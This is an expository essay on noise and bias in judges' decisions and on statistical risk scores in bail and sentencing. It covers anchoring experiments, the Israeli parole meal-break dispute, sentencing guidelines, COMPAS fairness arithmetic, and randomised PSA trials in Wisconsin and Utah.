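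*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether sentencing demands influence legal professionals even when the demands are clearly irrelevant. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience considered the case of a fictitious woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. They then said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence. Those who had seen nine months gave longer sentences than those who had seen three.

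To make it clear that the number was random, the researchers ran another experiment in which participants threw dice and wrote the result on the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded so that they always came up as three or nine. Although 79% of these participants said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, those who threw a nine gave longer sentences. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman puts the averages at about eight months after a nine and five months after a three.

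According to Englich, the people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with some initial experience of criminal courts, although Kahneman's book and many later accounts describe them as experienced judges. The correction matters less because experienced judges and prosecutors showed the same effect in the random-number experiment. Across the studies that Englich reviews, experience did not reduce the effect, though the experienced judges were more certain of their answers.

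Less artificial anchors also influence judges. Judges gave longer sentences when a journalist asked whether the sentence would be above or below three years than when the journalist asked about one year. A heckler's shout of "Give him five years in jail!" had a similar effect. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested over 600 trial judges in three countries and found that anchors affected both damages and sentences in hypothetical cases. Judges also passed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, perhaps because 36 months sounds longer than three years.

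This is good evidence that irrelevant numbers can influence a sentence, but weaker evidence of how much they do so in court, where a judge has heard days of testimony and several numbers besides the prosecutor's. The defence can propose its own number, but Englich finds that defence lawyers' recommendations also shift towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without their noticing. She suggests letting the defence make its final case first. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes an analysis of legal anchoring that likewise concludes that a counter-anchor helps only somewhat, and that the effect is weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones.

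### One or two cues at a bail hearing

In 2003, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami published a study of several hundred bail hearings in two London courts. Magistrates, who are volunteers without a law degree, probably made most of the decisions. Magistrates generally say that they weigh many factors, as the law requires, but a much simpler rule predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed many factors.

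In one of the courts, the rule was to refuse bail or impose conditions if any of three things was true, checked in this order: the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions, an earlier court had been restrictive, or the police had been restrictive. If none was true, the accused got unconditional bail. The rule stops at the first one that is true, so one or two facts often settle the decision, and none of the three concerns the alleged crime or the accused person's ties to the community.

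A rule can predict a decision without describing how anyone reached it. If prosecutors oppose bail mainly for dangerous people, a magistrate who carefully studies every fact will usually agree with them, and the simple rule will fit her decisions well. But Dhami found that the earlier decisions by police, courts and prosecutors were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so she concluded that magistrates were "passing the buck". The prosecutors may still have known something that the observers did not record.

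Parole boards in the United States have shown a similar pattern. *Evaluation diagnosis and prediction in parole decision making*, a study of the Pennsylvania board, found that the final decision agreed with the interviewer's recommendation 98% of the time in a pilot sample of 250 applicants. Judges who all follow the same cue will be very consistent, but their decisions will be only as accurate as the cue.

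### The parole boards and the meal break

The most famous study of inconsistent judges, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average and presided over two parole boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker. They decided about 23 cases a day, spending roughly six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

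About 65% of prisoners got a favourable ruling at the start of each session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end, then jumped back to about 65% after the judge had eaten. All eight judges ruled more favourably at the start of a session than at the end. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a favourable ruling fell by about 7.5% with each further decision in the day. When the researchers surveyed 16 board members, 15 thought that the order of cases made no difference, and none picked out the pattern in the data.

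Danziger and colleagues suspected that mentally tired judges fall back on the easiest decision, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings took longer to reach (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). But the study measured neither fatigue nor hunger, and it could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

In the "nearly zero" figure, the researchers counted postponed decisions as rejections. Postponements made up 48.4% of rejections, or about 31% of all rulings, so many of the rejected prisoners would have had another review about a month later. The drop was also less steep for most prisoners than the famous graph suggests. The graph covers the first 95% of the cases in each session, but over the first 80%, the fall was about 45 percentage points.

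This interpretation depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined the data along with 227 further decisions and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and other people involved. They concluded that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and within each session prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole regardless of when the judge had last eaten.

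In their reply, Danziger and colleagues reported that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) considers this inconclusive because they did not say whether the effect had become smaller. Danziger and colleagues also denied that the prison of origin determined the order of cases, but they had data on this for only five of the 50 days.

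Scheduling could also explain the pattern, even if judges do not tire. Suppose, in round numbers, that every favourable ruling takes seven minutes and every refusal takes five, and that the judge will not start a case she cannot finish before lunch. With six minutes left, she will hear the next case only if it will end in a refusal. If it will end in a favourable ruling, it will be the first case after the break. The last ruling of a session will then tend to be unfavourable and the first ruling of the next favourable, even though lunch has no effect on her decisions.

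Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated such a judge, using the real average durations of rulings and the real share of favourable ones. The simulated judge's favourable rulings dropped much as they had in Israel. The judge needed to know only roughly how long a case would take, not how it would turn out, and a thick file or the presence of a lawyer might reveal that. But Danziger and colleagues say that the judges had no details until the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed the judge's foresight, the drop shrank to about 15 percentage points, and the rest came from how the original study had cut off the end of each session. Scheduling could therefore explain nearly all of the pattern or only a modest part of it, depending on what the judges could guess about the next case.

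Glöckner also doubted the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% divides the odds of success by about 35, whereas an experiment on mental depletion across 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. Fatigue after hours of real hearings might well be stronger than any produced in a laboratory, but it would have to be much stronger to explain such a large fall.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect in 804 newly collected parole rulings from the same setting, made on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. The decline did not depend on whether the prisoner had a lawyer, and the paper's tests gave little support to Glöckner's scheduling explanation. This is useful evidence but not an independent replication, because two of the paper's four authors also worked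 on the 2011 study.

The two studies also give different accounts of how the order of cases was set. According to the 2011 study, it depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. In the 2025 data, only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer, and officials told the researchers that the prison service had set the order at random. Neither account matches what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews.

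Meier and colleagues then used the order of cases to test whether early release leads to more crime. They estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowers his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If that is right, the late refusals were bad decisions as well as inconsistent ones. But the figure is hard to believe, because it implies about 60 fewer returns for every 100 extra releases, when only about half of the prisoners who served their full term returned to prison. Prisoners with better prospects may have tended to come earlier in the session, which would produce both more parole and less reoffending among the early cases. The researchers checked many recorded characteristics and found no sign of this, but they had no record of what people said at the hearings.

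The order of cases seems likely to affect these boards' decisions, but probably much less than the 2011 study reported, and nobody has established that hunger is the cause. The direction of the effect also varies. Meier and colleagues mention asylum judges who decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. The 2011 study's finding of no significant difference between Jewish and Arab prisoners is also in doubt. *Access to Justice via Parole*, which analysed 2,361 Israeli cases, found significantly lower odds of parole for the minority group after allowing for other factors.

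Chatziathanasiou objects to the study's popularity with people who want courts to use software. If judges really jailed people because they were hungry, almost any software would look like an improvement, and few people would ask what new biases it introduced. The asylum figures and the anchoring experiments are better evidence that judges are inconsistent, but fewer people quote them, perhaps because they are less entertaining.

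### Sentencing by table

Legislators tried to reduce noise in sentencing long before anyone proposed using machine learning to do it. In 1984 the United States Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for federal courts, partly because studies had found that judges gave very different sentences on identical files. The guidelines, which took effect in 1987, work much like a hand-written program. Each crime has a base level, the judge adds or subtracts levels for particular facts, and a table converts the total and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months. Robbery starts at level 20, brandishing a gun adds five levels, and a prompt guilty plea usually takes off three. At the resulting level 22, someone with little or no criminal record faces 41 to 51 months.

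At first, judges could depart from the range only for unusual reasons, which they had to explain and a higher court could review. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated in 1999 that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the guidelines and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, afterwards. The improvement was real but modest for a system that took away so much discretion. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and Rachlinski and Wistrich describe the variation among federal judges as still robust.

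Many judges hated the sentencing guidelines. More than 200 trial judges held them unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them in 1989. In their book *Fear of Judging* (1998), the law professor Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes complained that calculation had replaced judgement of the whole person. The original guidelines treated a defendant's age, education, work record and family ties as not ordinarily relevant to the sentence, though many judges wanted to weigh them. Stith and Cabranes also argued that much of the lost discretion had gone to prosecutors, who could shape the sentencing range through the charges they brought and the facts they chose to press. Statistics on judges would largely miss any noise that had moved to prosecutors' decisions.

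Judges who follow a sentencing table can also apply a bad rule very consistently. For years the federal guidelines, following Congress, treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Most people sentenced for crack were Black, and in 2010 Congress cut the ratio to 18 to one. Judges who applied the old ratio faithfully would have given similar sentences for similar amounts of crack, so they would have done well in a study of noise.

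Scotland's arrangement is looser. A sheriff must have regard to any relevant guideline from the Scottish Sentencing Council and give reasons if she does not follow it. The council's first guideline, which took effect in 2018, set out the principles and purposes of sentencing but contained no table of sentence lengths. This approach gives sheriffs more freedom to fit a sentence to the offender, but it also allows sentences to vary more from one sheriff to another.

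## Do statistical risk scores predict better than judges?

A risk score avoids the noise in judges' decisions because the same recorded facts always produce the same number. But like a sentencing table, it can be consistently wrong. The case for using one in court depends on how accurate it is, and on whether judges, who also know facts the score doesn't use, are more accurate.

### How a score is built

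The American foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for bail hearings. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its designers seem to have estimated the weights by logistic regression and then rounded them to whole numbers, so that anyone can add them up. To score the risk of missing court, the PSA adds one point each for a pending charge, a previous conviction, and a missed court date more than two years ago. It adds two points for one missed date in the past two years, or four for two or more. A table then converts the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6.

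Reid and Shaw, the two men in the invented bail case, each get one point for previous convictions and two for missing a court date last year. If neither has another charge pending, each man's total is three points, which corresponds to a score of 4 in the table.

COMPAS is harder to check because Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company that sells it, publishes little about how it works. *Psychological AI*, an article critical of such tools, states that COMPAS has more than 130 undisclosed variables. Equivant has replied that most of these concern people's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score uses only six inputs. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the score found something close to a weighted sum.

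Most tools in use are of this older statistical kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The evidence is mixed on whether such advanced methods forecast crime better than simple ones. Advanced methods bring the largest gains with rich data such as text or video, whereas a criminal record can be summarised in a few numbers. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, cite a survey in which about two thirds of American counties reported using a simple tool before trial.

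### How accurate the scores are

The share of correct predictions is a misleading measure of accuracy. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a program that always predicts "will not reoffend" is right more than 95% of the time but never identifies anyone who will. Most researchers instead report the area under the curve, or AUC. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that a randomly selected reoffender has a higher score than a randomly selected person who did not reoffend.

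In a small example of the calculation, two defendants missed court and had scores of 5 and 2, while three attended and had scores of 4, 2 and 1. That makes six pairs of one person who missed court and one who attended. The defendant with a 5 outscores all three attenders. The other defendant who missed court outscores one attender, ties with another, which counts as half, and scores lower than the third. The AUC is therefore 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks people no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The "curve" is a graph of how many reoffenders are correctly flagged against how many other people are wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off.

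A risk score with an AUC of 0.70 predicts much better than chance but still makes many mistakes. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, and that the scores of those who would miss court and those who would attend follow bell curves of the same width. If the court detained the 300 defendants with the highest scores, about 146 of them would have missed court and 154, more than half, would have attended. If it detained 300 defendants at random, only about 90 of them would have missed court.

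Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and were independent of the tools' developers. The AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Desmarais and colleagues describe their results as "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call theirs "poor to moderate". The two ranges overlap so much that these labels mostly reflect different expectations, and Fazel and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed benchmark for a good AUC.

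The sentencing evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Fazel and colleagues found 36 studies covering almost 600,000 people, but rated 14 of the 16 large independent ones as having a high risk of bias. Small studies and those that a tool's developers helped write tended to report better results. Only one of the 16 was about COMPAS. For OASys, which the prison and probation services use in England and Wales, the review found only validations by its developers.

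An AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged, though a sheriff who read "15%" for a man whose true risk was 30% might well decide differently. A tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it rates at a 10% risk reoffend. Only two of the 36 studies reported any measure of calibration. Both tested Static-99, a tool for people convicted of sexual offences. It predicted 90% more reoffenders than there were in one study and 30% more in the other, although chance could explain the 30% gap.

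Calibration is especially likely to fail when a court uses a tool developed elsewhere, because reoffending rates differ between places. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who mainly reviewed studies published between 2010 and 2025, conclude that the evidence cannot establish which tool is most reliable or how any of them would perform outside the places where researchers tested it. An AUC measured in the United States is therefore a poor guide to how well the same score would work in a Scottish sheriff court.

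### Why the comparison with judges is hard

Testing whether a score predicts better than a judge is difficult because outcomes exist only for the defendants whom judges released. A defendant in custody has no chance to miss court, so researchers cannot check either forecast against what that defendant would have done if released. They call this the selective labels problem.

If the sheriff releases every man with a hospital letter like Shaw's and detains every man like Reid, the court's records will show that 11% of the released men with this criminal history missed court. An analyst who fits a formula to those records without a variable for letters will assign Reid an 11% risk too, although his true risk is about 30%. Checking the formula against the same records will not reveal the mistake, because they contain no outcomes for men like Reid. The analyst will conclude that the sheriff detains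 low-risk people, when the sheriff has used the letter well.

A second difficulty is that judges make decisions but do not usually state forecasts. A sheriff who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk or may be more lenient. The problem is worse at sentencing, because the judge may also want to punish the offender or deter others. A researcher who treats every decision as a forecast will count some decisions made for these reasons as errors. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

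### The New York simulations

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to solve both problems. It uses 758,027 cases from New York City in which a judge decided, between November 2008 and November 2013, whether to release a defendant before trial. Bail decisions suited the study because New York law required judges to consider mainly whether the defendant would return to court, which left less room for other aims than in sentencing.

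They first trained a program on the released defendants using gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They then applied the program to cases it had not been trained on. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. Selective labels cannot explain this result, because the records show what these defendants did after their release. Judges also released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%.

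The judges may still have had good reasons for choosing the people they detained. To test this, the researchers used the fact that the courts had effectively assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and stricter judges started with about the same mix of defendants, as in the asylum study. Suppose, in round numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90 releases and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk. Because all 90 went free, the records show how many of the remaining 80 missed court. The researchers can then compare that number with how many of the stricter judges' 80 releases missed court.

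The stricter judges detained additional people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest of those whom their lenient colleagues released. By following the predicted ranking, they could have prevented as many missed court dates with about half as many extra detentions.

This comparison works only for defendants whom at least some judges released. A city that let the program decide every case would also release people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers estimated their outcomes by first assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, then repeating the calculation with the assumption that they were riskier by various amounts. The gains persisted but shrank as the assumed risk increased.

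In the most favourable simulation, New York could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while detaining the same number of people, cut detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or made smaller cuts to both. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, although the simulated reductions extended to violent crime. The program could also reduce racial disparities in detention.

These gains come from simulations, and no court has achieved them. The simulations assume that judges always follow the program and that defendants, lawyers and police behave as before. The simulated program, which researchers fitted to the city's own records, also differs from the nine-item PSA. In the only trial to compare the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of unaided judges, held in Wisconsin, the PSA raised more false alarms than the judges did.

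The study's findings about the judges are harder to dismiss. The judges put too much weight on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. The researchers also trained a second program to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and following it would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The program applied the judges' habits consistently but lacked their knowledge of unrecorded facts. Its better result suggests that, in these cases, the harm from the judges' inconsistency outweighed the benefit of their extra knowledge.

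### Mistakes that no set of values explains

A judge could still object that the researchers have misunderstood her goals. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that gives her much more benefit of the doubt. The researcher looks for any combination of values and private information about the defendants that would make all her decisions sensible. If none exists, the researcher concludes that she makes systematic prediction mistakes.

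A judge with accurate beliefs detains people whose risk is above some threshold. The threshold may vary with age if she wants to be gentler with the young. But within one age group, the people she releases should on average fall below the threshold and the people she detains should fall above it. Suppose 45% of the young men she releases from the highest-risk group miss court, while no more than 25% of the young men she detains from the lowest-risk group would have done so. Her threshold would have to be at least 45% and at most 25%, which is impossible. Researchers can put an upper limit on the second figure, even though those men stayed in jail, because more lenient judges released similar men.

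Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases in a sample from the same New York records. Twelve failed. One or two of the 25 might fail by chance, and correcting for this reduced the number to five if the judges' values could vary with a defendant's race and age, or to six or eight under other assumptions about their values. The estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the five failures. It is a share of these busy judges, not of decisions, and a judge who passes may still make mistakes that the test cannot detect. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed.

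The judges who failed tended to underreact to risk, treating the safest and the most dangerous defendants too much alike. Every judge's largest errors concerned people, mostly Black defendants, in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. All 25 judges passed in the middle of the range. A score might therefore help most with defendants whose predicted risk is furthest from the average, cases that many people would expect a judge to find easy.

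The test relies heavily on the assumption that unrecorded facts affect a judge's forecast but not her values. Her values may still depend on recorded facts such as the defendant's age or race or the seriousness of the charge. A single mother with nobody to look after her children is more likely to miss a hearing, and jailing her also does more harm. A judge who releases her for the children's sake may understand the risk, but enough decisions like this could make the judge fail the test. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge the problem and try several versions of the assumption, but no data on recorded facts could rule the problem out.

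They also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The rule did better for most values assigned to the harm of a needless detention, but for a middle range of values it did no better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the result was even more ambiguous when the rule replaced all the judges. So the evidence that some judges make avoidable mistakes is stronger than the evidence that software should replace judges in general. Both studies use records from the same city and the same five years, before New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

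### Lay people against the formula

Experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using past defendants whose later conduct is on record. Researchers show participants a short description of each defendant and ask whether that person reoffended. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, people recruited online, with little or no experience of criminal justice, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Critics of risk scores often cite this result.

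Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design made the participants look more skilled than they were. The experimenters told them after each answer whether they were right, and sheriffs rarely get such quick feedback. In later experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse. The descriptions also gave only a few relevant facts, always in the same order, and left out the reports, pleas and faces that compete for attention in a courtroom. Neither the experiments with feedback nor those without it tested judges.

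Older research found that formulas had a smaller advantage over people in predicting reoffending than in other fields. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) re-examines the 136 studies that Grove, Meehl and others collected. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but only three studies of reoffending recorded accuracy, and they found people and formulas about equal. One plausible explanation is that age and criminal history contain most of what anyone can know in advance about reoffending, so people and formulas both soon reach the limit of what they can predict.

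### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) summarises the finding that the tool made errors about equally often for Black and white defendants, but of different kinds. Among people whom the police did not arrest again, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high score meant much the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were correct, and they are mathematically compatible.

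In a hypothetical example, a tool assesses two groups of 100 people that differ only in their base rate, the share who reoffend. In both groups, the tool labels 60% of the people who will reoffend as high-risk (its detection rate), and 60% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend (its precision).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend (base rate) | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (60%) | 30 | 12 |
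| Everyone labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk but will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20 / 50 = 40% | 8 / 80 = 10% |

A harmless member of group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless member of group B. In general,

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

where b is the base rate. If precision and the detection rate are the same for both groups and the base rates are not, the false positive rates must differ. The only escape is a tool that makes no false alarms or one that catches nobody.

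A designer can equalise the false positive rates by raising group B's to 40%. But if the detection rate stays at 60%, the score would label 32 harmless people in group B high-risk instead of eight. Only 12 of the 44 people with that label in group B would reoffend, so "high-risk" would mean a 27% chance of reoffending in group B and a 60% chance in group A. A sheriff would need to know the accused's group to interpret the label.

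The same arithmetic applies to human judges. If two groups have different base rates, even a fair-minded judge cannot equalise all three measures when deciding whom to detain. With a score, researchers can at least calculate these measures and argue about which to equalise.

Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools were generally about as accurate for one racial group as for another, although in three comparisons they were notably less accurate for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that such studies mostly use the measure of fairness that Northpointe relied on, and that comparing false positive rates might have led to a different conclusion. Leaving a characteristic out of a tool does not guarantee fairness. Tools that ignore sex can overestimate women's risk, because women reoffend less than men with the same record.

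### What a good forecast leaves undecided

In the example of 1,000 defendants, the court detained the 300 with the highest scores. Of the 100 with the highest scores, about 60 would have missed court if released and 40 would have attended. Detaining the next 200 prevents 86 more missed court dates but also detains 114 people who would have attended. The tool and its AUC are the same whether the court detains 100 people or 300. The extra detentions are worthwhile only if a needless detention is less than about three-quarters as bad as a missed court date (86 / 114), and a validation study cannot determine whether it is.

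Someone also has to choose what a risk score predicts. Most studies of reoffending count new arrests or convictions, because there is no complete record of crimes. Suppose that 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates will be 20% and 10%. A tool fitted to these records may well rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and a study that measures reoffending by arrests will find the tool accurate. The base rates in the COMPAS dispute could be skewed in the same way.

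Missed court dates depend less on policing, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use them. But court records may count both Shaw's absence with a burst appendix and another defendant's flight abroad as failures to appear. The Scottish bail test also covers interference with witnesses, which the PSA does not predict. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) objects more broadly that such research reduces a case to a single outcome, even though what happens to a defendant depends on decisions at several hearings.

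Risk is at most one of several considerations at sentencing. In Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores but not to let them determine the sentence. An accurate forecast that a shoplifter will steal again may help a judge choose between a fine and drug treatment, but it doesn't help her decide how many months in prison the theft deserves.

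## What happens when a judge is given a machine's recommendation?

Courts that use risk scores generally give them to a judge, who is free to override them. A tool that forecasts better than the judge will not necessarily improve her decisions. She may ignore it, override it in the wrong cases, or follow it so closely that she detains Shaw along with Reid despite the hospital letter.

Bad overrides can quickly erase a tool's advantage. Suppose a tool's recommendations are right in 70 of 100 cases, and a sheriff overrides 20 of them at random. About 14 of the recommendations she rejects were right and six were wrong, so she ends up with about 62 correct decisions, eight fewer than if she had followed every recommendation. To beat the tool, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides, even though only 30% of its recommendations are wrong. A sheriff who would get 65 cases right on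 her own could still do this if she can tell which cases she understands better than the tool does.

### The Wisconsin trial

The best evidence on what judges do with a score comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and tested the PSA, the nine-item score for bail hearings. As *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes, a clerk numbered each case as it came in. In even-numbered cases only, staff gave the court a printout with the person's scores, the criminal record behind them and a recommendation.

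Court officials called commissioners held these first hearings. They chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no money down, and cash bail, which the accused must deposit to go free. In every case they also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes told them about the accused person's job, family and time in the area.

The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months. Researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares these recommendations with what the commissioners did.

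| PSA's recommendation and commissioner's decision | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, commissioner signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

In this table, commissioners agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had the printout and in 70% when they had not seen it, so the printout accounts for fewer than six decisions in every hundred. The 75.5% figure alone would make the PSA look far more influential than it was. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the rate at which judges who had the score followed it, but that is the rate without the printout. Commissioners imposed cash bail in roughly 25% of cases in both groups, and the printout affected who got it more than how many people did.

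To tell whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to count two kinds of error: releasing somebody who then misses court or offends, and imposing cash bail on somebody who would have behaved well without it. Because of the selective labels problem, the records do not show how often cash bail was needless. But because the groups were randomised, both should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If one group has more of them among those released, it must have fewer among those given cash bail. So the researchers could measure the difference in needless cash bail between the groups without knowing how much there was in either.

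In the data that Imai and colleagues first published, commissioners gave 705 signature bonds in each group. In the group without the printout, 218 of the people given these bonds missed court, and police arrested or cited 211 for a new offence. In the group with the printout, the figures were 221 and 202. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. When commissioners moved towards the PSA's recommendation, the change seems to have made their decisions worse about as often as it made them better.

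### The score on its own

No group in the trial left the decision to the PSA alone. In the first column, commissioners released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. It is unknown how the 89 people whom commissioners required to post cash bail against the PSA's recommendation would have behaved if released. In a longer draft with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated the best and worst results that any behaviour by people in that position could produce. Even in the best case for the PSA, following it alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners' own decisions, without significantly reducing wrongful releases.

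Whether that makes the commissioners better depends on how much harm a needless restriction does compared with a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the commissioners were clearly preferable if a needless restriction does at least 1.63 times as much harm, and for new violent crime if it does at least 0.35 times as much. Below those ratios, the data did not show whether the commissioners or the PSA were better. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

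This result partly reflects a local choice about how strict the recommendations should be. The PSA calculates scores the same way everywhere, but each area has its own framework for turning them into recommendations, and Dane County's recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. A more lenient framework based on the same scores would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the people who went on to offend.

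The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the commissioners, and less accurate overall. But like the PSA, it received only a short list of facts about age, charges and record, without the affidavit or anything the lawyers said.

### Why the outcomes stayed the same

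The full trial supports the early results. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe modest changes in the commissioners' decisions in a summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% without it. But the share of people who faced a new arrest or citation before their case ended did not change significantly (28% with the printout and 27% without), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

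Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. The second is that bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail, so even with a perfect forecast, judges could not have prevented much misbehavior by improving their bail decisions.

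The printout did make decisions more consistent. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report on 2,262 arrests, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout. They call this change strong. People with similar records may well have been treated more equally as a result, though a weak score can also make decisions consistently wrong.

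Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse the trial's decisions as those of a single "human judge", so their results cannot show whether some commissioners used the printout better than others. Such differences could matter a good deal. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin records to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examines how far the measured effect depends on which judges take part.

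### Harsher judges in Utah

In a second trial, in four Utah counties, the disagreement ran in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases in which judges made the first decision about release from paper files, without a hearing. The judges had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and the results of any criminal record search they chose to run. In about half the cases they also had the PSA.

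The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of these people. On the paper's figures, judges released about 20% of that group when they had not seen the recommendation and about 28% when they had. Overall agreement between the judges and the PSA rose from roughly 42% to 48%, an increase similar to Wisconsin's, where agreement was already much higher. The PSA's recommendations were therefore too lenient for these judges and too harsh for those in Wisconsin.

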